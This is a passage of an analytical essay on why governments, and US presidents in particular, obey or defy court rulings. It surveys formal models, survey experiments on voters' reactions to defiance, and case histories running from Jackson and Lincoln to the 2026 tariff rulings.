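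If voters think that judges object to laws for partisan reasons, as often to good ones as to bad ones, the left side is 1 and they learn nothing from a ruling. The model also treats voters as one person. In a divided country, a president's supporters and opponents may have opposite views of the judges' record, and a president who needs only the supporters could defy the court safely. A veto also fails if voters never hear about the ruling or cannot remove the government. Finding out whether real voters reason anything like this takes surveys and experiments.

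### Acting together

People who agree that the government has broken the rules still have to act, and a person who protests alone may suffer for nothing. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the control of officials as a coordination problem among citizens.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A ruler tries to take 3 from each of two groups. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups resist. Each group therefore loses 1 if both resist, 3 if it submits, and 4 if it resists alone. Both submission and resistance can last, because each group does best by matching the other. A group should resist if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to join.

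A court ruling can raise that estimate. It publicly identifies a breach on a particular day, and people who hear about it know that others have too. If everyone, including the ruler, expects a ruling to set off resistance, the ruler will not cross the line. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing, because officials respect them out of their own interest. He applies the idea to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which the king's opponents united to depose him.

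But rulers rarely treat everyone equally badly. Suppose the ruler takes 3 from one group and gives 1 of it to the other. Resisting would burden the favoured group and end its share, so a clear signal won't lead it to act unless it fears it will be next. Weingast stresses that citizens find such asymmetries hard to resolve by themselves. A court protecting an unpopular minority faces this problem.

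Stephenson's voters need well-informed judges, but citizens in a coordination problem need only a signal that others will act on. A court might therefore gain strength from an unpopular ruling if the government obeys it, because everybody learns that governments back down. The account fails where the government can keep the ruling out of the news, where parliament or a popular president can send a competing signal, or where half the country expects the other half to ignore the judges.

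### Judges as insurance

Politicians may also protect courts because they expect to need them. Adams's Federalists did this only after they had lost the election. A party that expects to lose can do better by supporting independent courts while it still governs.

J. Mark Ramseyer proposed in 1994 that politicians will want independent judges when they expect elections to continue but do not expect to keep winning them. Otherwise they will prefer judges they can control. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, applied this to the people who write constitutions. They should adopt judicial review when the chance of losing office, multiplied by the harm of losing it, exceeds the harm from judges who may rule against them. If losing office would do a party 10 units of harm and independent judges would do it 3, the party should want the judges only if its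 chance of defeat is above 30 percent.

William Landes and Richard Posner had explained independent courts differently, as a way for politicians to make lasting promises. Ginsburg reasons that their theory and his own make opposite predictions about dominant parties. If courts exist to make promises believable, a dominant party should have to accept a strong court, because smaller parties fear a dominant party most. If courts are insurance, as Ginsburg argues, a dominant party should want a weak one.

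Ginsburg studied 18 constitutional courts set up in post-communist countries. He measured political dominance by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs in an early election. Where the gap was larger, courts tended to have fewer judges, shorter terms and less open access. The result was statistically significant for the number of judges and for an index of all three features, but not for terms or access separately. France fits the same pattern. Charles de Gaulle, who was confident of winning, let only a few officials bring cases to the Constitutional Council. In 1974 Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose party was small, opened it to minority groups in parliament.

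This is decent evidence about how politicians design courts, but not much evidence about whether they obey them. Russia's court had a promising design by Ginsburg's measures, with fifteen judges, life terms and open access. Yet Vanberg reports that federal and regional authorities persistently delayed or ignored its decisions.

The account explains obedience only if the same parties meet repeatedly. *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 2001) offers such an "alternating-parties" explanation. Suppose that defying a ruling today is worth 3 to the governing party, and that an obeyed court would save it 10 when it is in opposition. If the party expects to spend half its time in opposition, it loses 5 by destroying the habit of obedience, which is more than it gains, so it complies. If it expects to spend only a fifth of its time in opposition, it loses 2,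 so it defies the ruling. The Liberal Democratic Party governed Japan for most of the postwar period, and Ramseyer and Rasmusen found that judges there received worse postings after acquitting leftist politicians of breaking campaign laws.

The weakest part of the insurance argument is its assumption that if one party defies the courts, its rivals will later defy them too, and that if it complies, they will comply. A party that expects its opponents to ignore the courts whatever it does has no reason to obey rulings now for the sake of protection later.

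The danger of losing office also varies widely between countries. Epperly and Zeng (2024), in *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance*, measure this risk by combining political competition with the share of a country's former leaders who were jailed, exiled or killed after leaving power. By 1970 that share was over 60 percent in Venezuela and zero in India. Across 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006, courts were more independent where the combined risk was higher. But Epperly and Zeng suggest that the effect could reverse if a party thinks the court has sided with its enemies, because an independent court would then be part of the danger. The insurance account may also extend to dictators who fear what happens after they fall, as *The Case for Independent Courts* (2024) argues, although Ginsburg had written that autocrats have no need for judicial review.

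Boston and colleagues (2023), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, offer a rival explanation in which judges gain independence as a by-product of a divided legislature, not because politicians want insurance against losing power. Such a legislature passes few laws, which leaves policy for judges to make, and it is too weak to punish them. Ginsburg's test cannot rule this out, because a small gap between the largest parties could mean fear of defeat, deadlock or both. Studying a legislature that works well under a government expecting to lose would help separate the two explanations. The insurance theory predicts that the court will grow stronger there, while Boston and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect it.

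### Cases that could separate the explanations

Many acts of obedience fit all these models, so unusual cases are more useful for distinguishing them. A president who cannot run again and whose party is sure to lose has few votes to protect but a strong interest in how the next government treats courts. If such presidents obey, that favours insurance over fear of backlash as the explanation. A dominant party's defiance would be much less useful for distinguishing the two, because a safe majority weakens both motives.

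A ruling on a breach that everyone has already recognised would help test Stephenson's model against Weingast's. Stephenson's voters would learn nothing from the ruling, so they should not change their behaviour. Weingast's citizens might still act, because each would expect the others to treat the ruling as a signal to act.

Governments also obey rulings when hardly anybody is watching. Even at the height of its nonacquiescence, the Social Security Administration honoured the rulings that individual claimants had won. Few voters would have noticed if it had cheated those claimants too, and no scattered public was waiting for a signal to act. The insurance account could explain this compliance only if the party in power thought that withholding a single benefit cheque would damage its own protection later, which seems far-fetched. The risk of contempt and the habits of government lawyers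 are likelier reasons, and they may explain much of the routine compliance that these models attribute to voters and parties.

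## Do voters punish governments that defy courts?

Vanberg's and Stephenson's models both depend on voters thinking less of a government when it ignores a court. Past cases are poor evidence of whether real voters do this, because governments rarely defy rulings openly and can choose which ones to defy. In *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson (2025) therefore described invented cases of defiance to randomly chosen groups of people.

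### Invented defiance, real respondents

The first experiment took place in Germany in October 2020, before the public could get any COVID-19 vaccine. About 1,900 people read that the government planned to release a vaccine without finishing the legally required safety tests. Some read only this. Others also read that the Federal Constitutional Court had allowed the release, and a third group read that the court had prohibited it but the government would defy the ruling. Everyone then said whether they supported the government's action, whether they thought it was a legitimate use of power and how likely they were to take the vaccine. Driscoll and colleagues combined the answers into a scale of acceptance from 0 to 1.

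Acceptance of the plan averaged 0.49 when people read about no ruling, 0.50 when they read that the court approved the plan, and about 0.41 when they read that the government defied the court. The drop of 0.08 is about a third of a standard deviation, the same as if one person in twelve had switched from complete acceptance to complete rejection.

A similar test ran in four countries in July 2021. People read that a vaccine-resistant variant was spreading and that their national leader had announced a month-long lockdown, with a night curfew and substantial fines. Some also read about a court ruling, and the table shows how much their acceptance of the lockdown differed from that of people who read about no ruling.

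| | People | Leader defied the court | Court approved the lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 865 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Germany | 576 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| Hungary | 854 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Poland | 863 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

Defiance led to a statistically significant drop in support for the government only in the United States and Germany. Driscoll and colleagues chose Hungary and Poland because the ruling parties there had captured the constitutional courts, and the public knew it. They conclude that defiance reduces support for a government only where people think the court is independent.

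There is good evidence that voters in the United States and Germany punish governments that defy courts, but the evidence that Hungary and Poland are different is weaker. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the gap of 0.04 between the American and Hungarian results could easily be due to chance. The book's regressions show a significant drop of 0.07 among the Hungarians who most disapproved of their leader, although its text reports no penalty in Hungary at any level of approval. The four countries also differ in many ways besides their courts, so any contrast between them may have other causes.

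Reactions also depended on people's support for the rule of law, which Driscoll and colleagues measured with four questions about whether leaders must stay within legal limits. Among the third of people with the strongest support, defying the court over the lockdown lowered acceptance by 0.12 in the United States and 0.16 in Germany. Americans with weak support hardly reacted. In Hungary and Poland, even the strongest supporters showed no significant reaction.

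A court's approval did not significantly raise acceptance in any country. A leader who captures a court can therefore escape its objections but shouldn't expect its approval to persuade people.

Another group read that the leader had obeyed the court and dropped the lockdown. People accepted this decision more than defiance, by 0.14 in the United States, 0.10 in Poland and 0.06 in Hungary. Driscoll and colleagues see this as a sign that people everywhere like leaders who follow the rules. But obeying the court also meant ending the lockdown, so anyone who hated lockdowns had a reason to approve that had nothing to do with courts.

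Voters seem to need more than a legal objection before they punish a government. *Support for Constitutional Rights During Crisis* describes a pandemic experiment in six countries in which some people read that legal experts thought restrictions on liberty might be unconstitutional. This reduced support for only a few of the most extreme policies, in three of the countries. A court ruling may have more effect because it settles the legal question, or because open defiance offends people who would not mind a disputed policy.

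Courts may not be unique in this, since defying a legislature can also lower public acceptance. In Germany, defying parliament lowered acceptance by 0.07, nearly as much as defying the court. Defying parliament also lowered acceptance in Poland, where defying the captured court had no significant effect. Americans showed no significant reaction when the president defied Congress over the lockdown.

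### Whose opinion can change

In an interview for *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* (Grossmann 2025), Nelson said that if Donald Trump ignored a court, any new loss of support would have to come from Republicans, because Democrats already objected to what he was doing and had little support left to withdraw. Nelson also warned that the effect on support "isn't enormous" and appears only among particular people, few of whom are Republicans upset by Trump's challenges to the rule of law.

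The lockdown experiment gives this argument some support. When there was no court ruling, estimated acceptance was 0.24 among Americans who most disapproved of the president and 0.93 among those who most approved. Defiance lowered acceptance by 0.08 among the president's strongest supporters and had no significant effect among his strongest opponents. But Driscoll and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory, and the difference in defiance's effect between the two groups was not statistically significant.

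An experiment they had run a few months earlier suggests the opposite. Americans and Germans read about a nearby state's leader who ordered every adult to get a COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers varied the leader's party and whether the leader had the constitutional court's approval or was defying the court. This time they asked three questions, including whether people would vote for the leader.

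Among Americans, acceptance of a governor from their own party was 0.53 when the court approved and 0.45 when the governor defied it. For a governor from the other party, it was 0.47 and 0.41. Germans penalised defiance by their own party's leader by 0.08 and by the other party's leader by 0.12. Voters from the other party can penalise defiance when they have some acceptance left to withdraw, as they might with an unnamed governor, but they have much less to withdraw from a president they have disliked for years.

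Supporters still matter more for elections, since a president loses no votes when people who would never have voted for him like him even less. The experiment is mildly encouraging about supporters, because Americans were no more accepting of an order their own party's governor issued in defiance of the court than of a court-approved order from the other party's governor.

### When partisans warm to defiance

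Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming (2024) reached a much less comforting result in *Executives Strike Back*. They recruited 810 Americans online and showed them mock newspaper articles. One described Supreme Court rulings against Democrats on abortion, student debt, guns and discrimination. It reported that President Joe Biden and Democratic governors called the decisions "reprehensible", accused the justices of partisanship and said they would not respect or enforce rulings that conflicted with fundamental rights. A matching article described Republican losses, including one over Trump's border wall, and attributed almost the same words to Trump and Republican governors. A comparison group read about an unrelated topic.

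Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for a president who had ignored a Supreme Court decision, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 7 (highly likely).

| | Unrelated article | Own party's leaders vow defiance | Other party's leaders vow defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.57 | 4.40 | 2.75 |
| Republicans | 2.16 | 3.37 | 1.96 |

Montgomery and colleagues overstate this a little when they describe it as partisans rewarding leaders who ignore the Court. Republicans who read about their own party's losses became more willing to vote for a defiant president, but their average stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they were still unlikely to do so. Only Democrats crossed the midpoint, and not by much. Still, a short article changed people's answers a lot, and the models work only if voters consistently oppose defiance.

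The findings conflict with *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* largely because the experiments were designed differently. Driscoll and colleagues kept the policy the same and varied what the court did, and nobody in their stories attacks the judges. Montgomery and colleagues varied the story told about the Court. Their articles combined a list of defeats, an accusation of bias and a promise of defiance from politicians whom readers trusted, so the experiment cannot show which of these changed people's minds. Some Democrats may simply have been angry about abortion. No one read about a leader who lost the same cases and obeyed, a comparison needed to tell whether defiance itself loses votes.

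Both results could be right. A president who ignores a ruling without explanation may lose some supporters, while one who has first persuaded them that the judges are partisan may lose very few. Stephenson's model predicts this too, since voters learn nothing from judges they think are biased. In practice, presidents who resist courts usually attack the judges, so the mock articles are closer to a real dispute than the bare lockdown story is. A better test would use one ruling and vary separately whether the president attacks the court and whether he obeys it.

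### A reserve of goodwill

In 1992, the political scientists Gregory Caldeira and James Gibson offered an influential account of why people might resist such attacks. They distinguished satisfaction with the Supreme Court's recent work from a deeper commitment to the Court as an institution. This reserve of goodwill lets a court disappoint people without losing its authority, because someone angry about a ruling can still want to keep the court. Researchers measure this commitment by asking, for example, whether it would be better to do away with the Court if it kept making decisions that most people disagreed with.

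Scholars dispute how well the reserve of goodwill survives unpopular rulings. Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argued in 2013 that Americans who see the Court as ideologically distant consider it less legitimate. Gibson and Nelson replied in 2015 that this link was weak. After *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, Gibson himself found a loss of legitimacy that was hard to reconcile with the older theory. A reserve built up over decades can presumably survive one unpopular ruling more easily than a long run of rulings against the same side.

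Approval polls measure satisfaction, so they are only indirect evidence about goodwill. Gallup figures cited by Montgomery and colleagues show that approval of the Supreme Court was 40 percent in September 2021, then a record low, and about the same two years later, when 62 percent of Republicans but only 17 percent of Democrats approved. In the group that read the unrelated article, Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support a president who ignored a ruling (3.5 versus 1.9 on the seven-point scale). Dissatisfaction may have been reducing goodwill. But the president was a Democrat, so the Democrats may just have trusted him to choose which rulings to ignore.

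Driscoll and colleagues think the public's commitment to the rule of law protects a court more than affection for the court does. They reason that if people followed courts they liked, a popular court's approval should help a government as much as its objection hurts. In their experiments, only the objection had an effect. This counts against a simple version of the goodwill theory, although Caldeira and Gibson were mainly trying to explain why people accept decisions they dislike.

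Partisanship may also affect commitment to the rule of law. Nelson found this commitment equally strong among Democrats and Republicans throughout the research for the book, but said in Penn State's *Professor's new book examines public perceptions of independent courts* that newer, preliminary data suggest it may now differ by party. Nelson also told Grossmann that news reports make matters worse by routinely identifying judges by the president who appointed them. Krehbiel saw one possible advantage for the Supreme Court, because Republicans may find it harder to dismiss a ruling against Trump if the majority includes justices he appointed.

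### Protecting independence on paper

If courts need to look independent, governments can weaken them through the rules that control judges' careers. Many countries leave judges' appointments, promotions and discipline to a judicial council. *Institutions of Independence?* (*Political Research Quarterly*, 2026) compares these councils in 47 European and neighbouring countries between 1945 and 2025. It measures compliance by experts' ratings of how often each government followed important court decisions it disagreed with.

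Having more judges on a judicial council was not by itself associated with more compliance. Giving the council more power was associated with more compliance where judges had a clear majority, but with less where politicians controlled it. In Poland, for example, reforms after 2015 gave politicians more control over who sat on the council, which kept its authority over judges' careers. Judges then had more reason to fear for their promotion if they ruled against the government.

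Free media and clean elections were more strongly associated with compliance than a council's membership or powers were on their own. This fits Vanberg's argument that governments obey when voters can see defiance and punish it. But the ratings of compliance, media freedom and elections all come from one expert-based project, and an expert who thinks well of a country may rate it higher on all three. Governments also design their own councils, so a government that already meant to obey its courts may have been more willing to create an independent council. The study uses earlier council rules to predict later compliance, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

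### From answers to votes and protest

Everyone in the court experiments learned about the defiance in a sentence or two, from a narrator they had no reason to doubt. In early 2025, by contrast, dozens of trial judges issued orders, and the Trump administration usually said that it was complying, appealed, or claimed another legal authority for the same act. Nelson told Grossmann that even he and his co-authors, who follow these cases professionally, could not keep track. The effect was small even when everyone knew about the defiance, so it will be smaller when most people don't know about it.

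Governments can also disguise defiance as an inability to comply. In *Evaluating Excuses*, Driscoll, Krehbiel and colleagues asked Germans about officials who failed to carry out a policy. Respondents were slightly more sympathetic to officials who blamed a lack of resources than to those who objected on principle. The policies did not come from courts, but the public may be similarly sympathetic to an agency that tells a judge it is short of staff.

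A lower score on a survey scale also does not necessarily mean a lost vote. Surveys that ask people whether they would vote for a defiant governor leave out the opponent. In a real election, a Republican who dislikes a Republican president's defiance must dislike it enough to stay at home or vote for a Democrat, and may care more about taxes or immigration than about any court. Krehbiel's 2021 study of actual elections in more than 70 countries, summarised by Montgomery and colleagues, found that voters were more likely to punish governments for non-compliance where respect for the judiciary was already an established norm. This is better evidence about votes than any survey experiment, but it also implies that voters are less likely to protect courts that have not yet earned such respect.

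Surveys are an even weaker guide to protest. People answer them alone and at no risk, whereas a demonstrator has to give up time, may face the police and needs others to turn up. Crowds have marched in support of judges, most famously in Pakistan, but these experiments would not have predicted when that would happen.

A government might still obey a court because it fears a backlash, even if none would have come. Krehbiel suggested to Grossmann that this fear may explain much of the reluctance to be seen ignoring a court. He did not know whether defying one trial judge would provoke a backlash or whether it would take defying many judges or the Supreme Court, and a government considering defiance has to guess too.

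## When have US presidents obeyed, and when have they refused?

A president who loses in court also has to guess, often within hours. Presidents have almost always obeyed, usually without protest, according to Fallon's *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age*. Arguments about their motives therefore rest on a handful of famous disputes, which differ in what the president stood to lose by obeying, who would have had to carry out a refusal, what Congress and the public wanted, and how clear the order was.

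### *Worcester v. Georgia* and a doubtful quotation

Andrew Jackson is famous for defying the Supreme Court in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), although the Court had not asked him to do anything. Georgia wanted the Cherokee to leave land that a federal treaty had set aside for them. In 1830 the state restricted white people from living there, and it later imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary living there with the Cherokee's permission. Chief Justice Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land and that Worcester's conviction was void. Jackson supposedly replied, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it."

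Finkelman (2025), in *Presidents, Adverse Supreme Court Rulings, and Respect for the Rule of Law*, traces this line to Horace Greeley, a newspaper editor who published it in 1864, long after Jackson's death. Finkelman finds no evidence that Jackson said it, and doubts that Greeley, a 21-year-old typesetter in 1832, ever met him. Greeley credited the story to a former congressman, so the line is late hearsay but could be genuine. Jackson did write to a friend in April 1832 that the decision had "fell still born" because the Court could not make Georgia obey. He was pleased that the Court failed, but this does not mean he refused an order.

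The Court had addressed its judgment to a Georgia court, which ignored it, and neither the justices nor Worcester's lawyers took the matter further. In 1833 Jackson persuaded Georgia's governor to release Worcester from prison. Finkelman attributes this to Jackson's respect for law as a former judge. Self-interest seems at least as likely, because South Carolina had just declared federal tariffs void within its borders and Jackson did not want Georgia to join its rebellion. The Cherokee still lost the land that the ruling should have protected.

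Finkelman also argues that Jackson did not defy the Court when he vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832. Marshall had held in 1819 that Congress could create such a bank. Jackson disagreed, and he was free to act on that view because a ruling that Congress may pass a law does not oblige a president to sign it.

### Lincoln and the prisoner in Fort McHenry

Abraham Lincoln came much closer to refusing outright. In the first weeks of the Civil War, troops could reach Washington by rail only through Maryland, where many sympathised with the Confederacy. Lincoln let his generals suspend habeas corpus along the route. A writ of habeas corpus orders a jailer to bring a prisoner before a judge, who decides whether the detention is lawful. In May 1861 soldiers arrested John Merryman, whom they suspected of helping to destroy railway bridges, and held him at Fort McHenry in Baltimore.

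Roger Taney, who had succeeded Marshall as chief justice, issued a writ to the general in charge, George Cadwalader. Cadwalader sent an aide to decline. Taney then sent a marshal to bring in Cadwalader for contempt, but the guards refused to let the marshal into the fort. Taney admitted that he had no force to overcome theirs. He wrote in his *Ex parte Merryman* opinion that only Congress could suspend the writ, and had a copy sent to Lincoln.

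Lincoln answered in a July message to Congress, asking whether he should let every other law go unexecuted and the government go to pieces to avoid violating one. His attorney general defended the refusal largely by denying that Taney had jurisdiction. Fallon calls this position "debatable at best, tendentious at worst", and notes that many commentators think Taney was right, because the Constitution mentions suspension in its article on Congress.

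Refusing was easy, since the soldiers only had to keep the gate shut. Congress was not sitting when Taney ruled. When it met, it approved Lincoln's military measures, and in 1863 it authorised him to suspend the writ. Lincoln knew what Taney had held and kept detaining people without trial. His defenders can point out that Taney was acting alone, addressed his writ to Cadwalader and never ordered the president to release anyone, but this excuses Lincoln only on a technicality.

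### Truman gives back the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, and Harry Truman's defence secretary had warned that a stoppage would endanger soldiers at the front. Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and a Justice Department lawyer told the trial judge that courts could not restrain the president's power. The argument caused such an outcry that Truman publicly distanced himself from it. He also told reporters that he would abide by the Supreme Court's decision.

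In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled 6–3 on 2 June that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure. Two of the four justices Truman had appointed voted against him. The same day, he told Sawyer to return the mills, and about 600,000 workers went on strike for 53 days.

Truman's obedience is some of the best evidence that presidents obey out of duty, because he believed he was giving up something vital to the war and had little personal reason to fear voters, having announced in March that he would not run again. But he would have had great difficulty refusing. Sawyer had left the companies' own executives in charge of the mills, so Truman would have needed them to keep working for him after their companies had won the case, or soldiers to replace them. Congress had considered giving presidents a power of seizure in 1947 and decided against it, and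 it refused again when Truman asked for that power after the ruling.

Truman could also have used the Taft–Hartley Act, which let him seek a court order delaying a strike for 80 days. He had opposed the act when Congress passed it, and thought it unfair to use it against a union that had already postponed its strike for longer than that. He therefore gave up the mills and accepted the strike.

### Soldiers for a court order

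Dwight Eisenhower had to decide whether to enforce a court's order against someone else. In September 1957 Orval Faubus, the governor of Arkansas, used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, although a federal judge had ordered the school to admit them. The judge then ordered Faubus to stop, and Faubus withdrew the Guard. A mob gathered at the school, and the police removed the students for their safety.

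Eisenhower had private doubts about how quickly the courts were pushing desegregation. In July he had told reporters he could not imagine sending troops to enforce a court's orders. He met Faubus and left believing the governor would back down. When the mob appeared, Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers and took command of the Arkansas National Guard. He told the country that "mob rule cannot be allowed to override the decisions of our courts."

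Eisenhower could have let the order fail by doing nothing, but he would have looked powerless against a governor who was openly obstructing a federal court. By acting, he angered many white southerners, whose votes his party wanted. He seems to have acted out of duty, although most Americans outside the South supported him. That duty was narrow. Fallon points out that presidents often did not try to impose the Supreme Court's reasoning on desegregation where state officials were not under a direct order.

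The school board then asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years because of the unrest. The Court refused in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), in an opinion that all nine justices signed individually. They held that state officials could not use disorder they had caused to justify denying the students their rights. *No One Is Above the Law* treats the case as settling that officials must comply with a binding order. Soldiers had got nine students into a school, but they could not stop Faubus from responding to the ruling by closing Little Rock's high schools for a year. Arkansas voters re-elected him.

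### Nixon looks for room

Richard Nixon had two disputes over the recordings he had secretly made in the White House. Investigators wanted them as evidence about the cover-up of a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. The nearest precedent came in 1807, when Marshall, sitting as a trial judge, ordered Thomas Jefferson to supply papers for the treason trial of Aaron Burr. Jefferson sent some of the papers, with passages removed. Finkelman counts this as obedience because the trial could go ahead, while Fallon counts it as partial refusal because Jefferson decided for himself what to withhold.

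In 1973 John Sirica, a federal trial judge, ordered Nixon to hand over tapes so that Sirica could decide what a grand jury should hear. An appeals court upheld the order on 12 October. Nixon's lawyers then negotiated for a week with Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor. The talks failed partly because Cox would not rule out going back to court for more presidential records, according to *Who Massacred Whom on That Saturday* (2019).

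Nixon then told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Cox, who was seeking the tapes. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third-ranking official, Robert Bork, fired Cox on 20 October. Telegrams of protest flooded Washington, and members of Congress began calling for impeachment. Three days later Nixon's lawyer told Sirica that the president would comply, because "this president does not defy the law." Duty may have played some part, but the timing suggests that the reaction in Congress and the country mattered more.

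A new prosecutor demanded more tapes in April 1974. In May Nixon listened to one of them, recorded on 23 June 1972, in which he approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. He knew handing it over could end his presidency. At the Supreme Court, his lawyer James St. Clair avoided saying plainly whether Nixon would accept a ruling against him. The White House had earlier said the president would obey a "definitive" decision, which left open what he would do if the justices were divided.

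On 24 July the Court ruled 8–0 in *United States v. Nixon* that Nixon must hand over the tapes. He had appointed the chief justice, who wrote the opinion, and two of the justices who joined it. Nixon recalled in his memoirs that his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told him the ruling was "tight as a drum". St. Clair announced that evening that the president would comply. The House Judiciary Committee began its public debate on impeachment the same day. Nixon released the June transcript on 5 August, most of his remaining Republican support collapsed, and he resigned within the week.

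Nixon would have needed few people to help him refuse in 1974, since he controlled the building where the tapes were. The greater obstacle was Congress, which would almost certainly have impeached him for defying the Court. If he obeyed, there was a slim chance that the tape would not end his presidency. Haig's remarks also suggest that a split decision would have given Nixon an excuse to keep arguing, which would explain why the justices took care to agree.

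### Tariffs under another name

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not allow Donald Trump to impose tariffs. The act allows a president to "regulate" imports in an emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Congress would have said so expressly if it had meant to give the president that power. The law firm Covington reported that Trump signed a proclamation that day ending the emergency tariffs. He signed another imposing a 10 percent tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used before. Customs stopped collecting the old tariffs at midnight on 24 February and began collecting the new ones a minute later.

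Section 122 allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. The administration could claim some judicial support for this move, because in 2025 a panel of the Court of International Trade had written that tariffs responding to trade deficits "fit under Section 122". A different panel of the same court disagreed in May 2026, holding 2–1 that Congress had meant deficits on particular measures used in the 1970s, which the government no longer publishes (Allen, Dvoretzky and colleagues, 2026, *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs*). But the ruling protected only three importers, one of them the State of Washington. The government appealed, and everyone else went on paying the tariffs.

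The temporary tariffs expired on 24 July, and a third set replaced them at once. The new tariffs cover 60 trading partners that supply 99 percent of US imports, at rates of 10 to 12.5 percent, according to *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (Wiseman and Anderson, 2026). They rest on section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices and sets no such time limit. The administration accuses all 60 partners of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. Richard Neal, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, called this justification "too convenient to be taken seriously." Two small importers have challenged it, and their lawyers argued at a hearing on 30 September that the government's report did not prove its case, according to Law360's *Trump's Rationale On Forced Labor Tariffs Misses, CIT Told*.

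Trump promptly obeyed the Court but kept most of his policy. The justices had ruled out tariffs under only one statute, so replacing them under others was not in itself defiance. It would look more like defiance by pretext if the forced-labour findings turned out to be a sham. Truman obeyed just as promptly but lost his policy, since he chose not to use another statute that was available to him.

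The ruling still limited Trump's power over tariffs. He had claimed that the emergency law let him set any rate for any country at any time. Now he must either accept limits on how high tariffs can be and how long they can last, or hold an investigation first. The day after the ruling, he said he would raise the 10 percent tariff to 15 percent, but he took no formal step to do so in the following days. Monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026, according to *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026).

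The administration resisted more over refunds, which the majority opinion did not address. Customs had repaid more than $115 billion by August, Rogelberg reported, but thousands of importers were still waiting in November. Some had made technical errors in their claims, and others had paid through a larger company that was the official importer.

The government particularly opposes automatic refunds on shipments whose tax bills are already final. It says those companies can sue, and the trade court has granted hundreds of refund orders, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). Barry Appleton, a law professor, told the Associated Press that the government seemed to have the better legal argument, but that small businesses might suffer. On 8 October the trade court certified a class of more than 330,000 importers,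 which could spare them from suing individually. The government had until 9 December to respond to the importers' request for payment.

### Duty, or fear of being abandoned?

Political scientists often explain obedience by what a president stands to lose, especially the support of Congress, officials and the president's own party, while lawyers more often cite duty. Fallon (2007), in *Executive Power and the Political Constitution*, argues that presidents complied both because they felt the Constitution obliged them to and because they feared disgrace and impeachment. The table compares the six main disputes.

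| Dispute | Cost of obeying or enforcing | Who would have carried out a refusal | Congress and public | The order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Worcester*, 1832 | A quarrel with Georgia | Georgia's officials | Divided | Clear, but addressed to a Georgia court |
| *Merryman*, 1861 | Freeing a suspected saboteur in wartime | Soldiers already guarding him | Congress later approved Lincoln's measures | Clear, but addressed to a general |
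| *Youngstown*, 1952 | Steel production in wartime | Sawyer and the companies' executives | Congress unwilling to allow seizure | Clear, addressed to Sawyer |
| Little Rock, 1957 | White southern support | Nobody, since inaction was enough | Majority support outside the South | Clear, addressed to state and local officials |
| *Nixon*, 1974 | The presidency | Nixon and a few aides | Moving towards impeachment | Clear, unanimous, addressed to Nixon |
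| *Learning Resources*, 2026 | Revenue and freedom to set rates | Customs officials | Voters unhappy about prices | Clear on the tariffs, silent on refunds |

Political support is a better explanation of who refused than how much a president stood to lose or whether he thought the judges were wrong. Lincoln, who refused, could expect Congress to back him, while Truman and Nixon, who obeyed, could not. Nixon obeyed even though he gave up more than any other president here, and Truman obeyed even though he, like Lincoln, thought the judges were wrong. This pattern fits Fallon's view that a president would not feel bound by a ruling if the president thought it badly wrong, the stakes were very high, and Congress and the public would mostly take the president's side.

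Lincoln's is the only clear refusal among the six, which is thin evidence, but Franklin Roosevelt's plans add to it. In 1935, while the Court was considering whether the government had to honour promises to pay its debts in gold, Roosevelt had a speech ready to explain why he would not carry out a ruling against him. He never gave it, because the Court left his policy intact. In 1942 he let the justices know that he would ignore them if they interfered with the military trial of German saboteurs, and they ruled for him a day after the hearing. Finkelman argues that presidents have consistently respected the Court's decisions. That is largely true of the decisions the Court made, but it leaves out those that a threat may have prevented.

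Duty still matters. A president fears being abandoned partly because other people believe that presidents must obey courts. Richardson gave up his job over a promise to protect the prosecutor's independence, and the public was furious because Nixon seemed to be putting himself above the law. If nobody else had felt that duty, Nixon would have had much less to fear. Whether presidents obey may therefore depend less on their own sense of duty than on that of the people they need.

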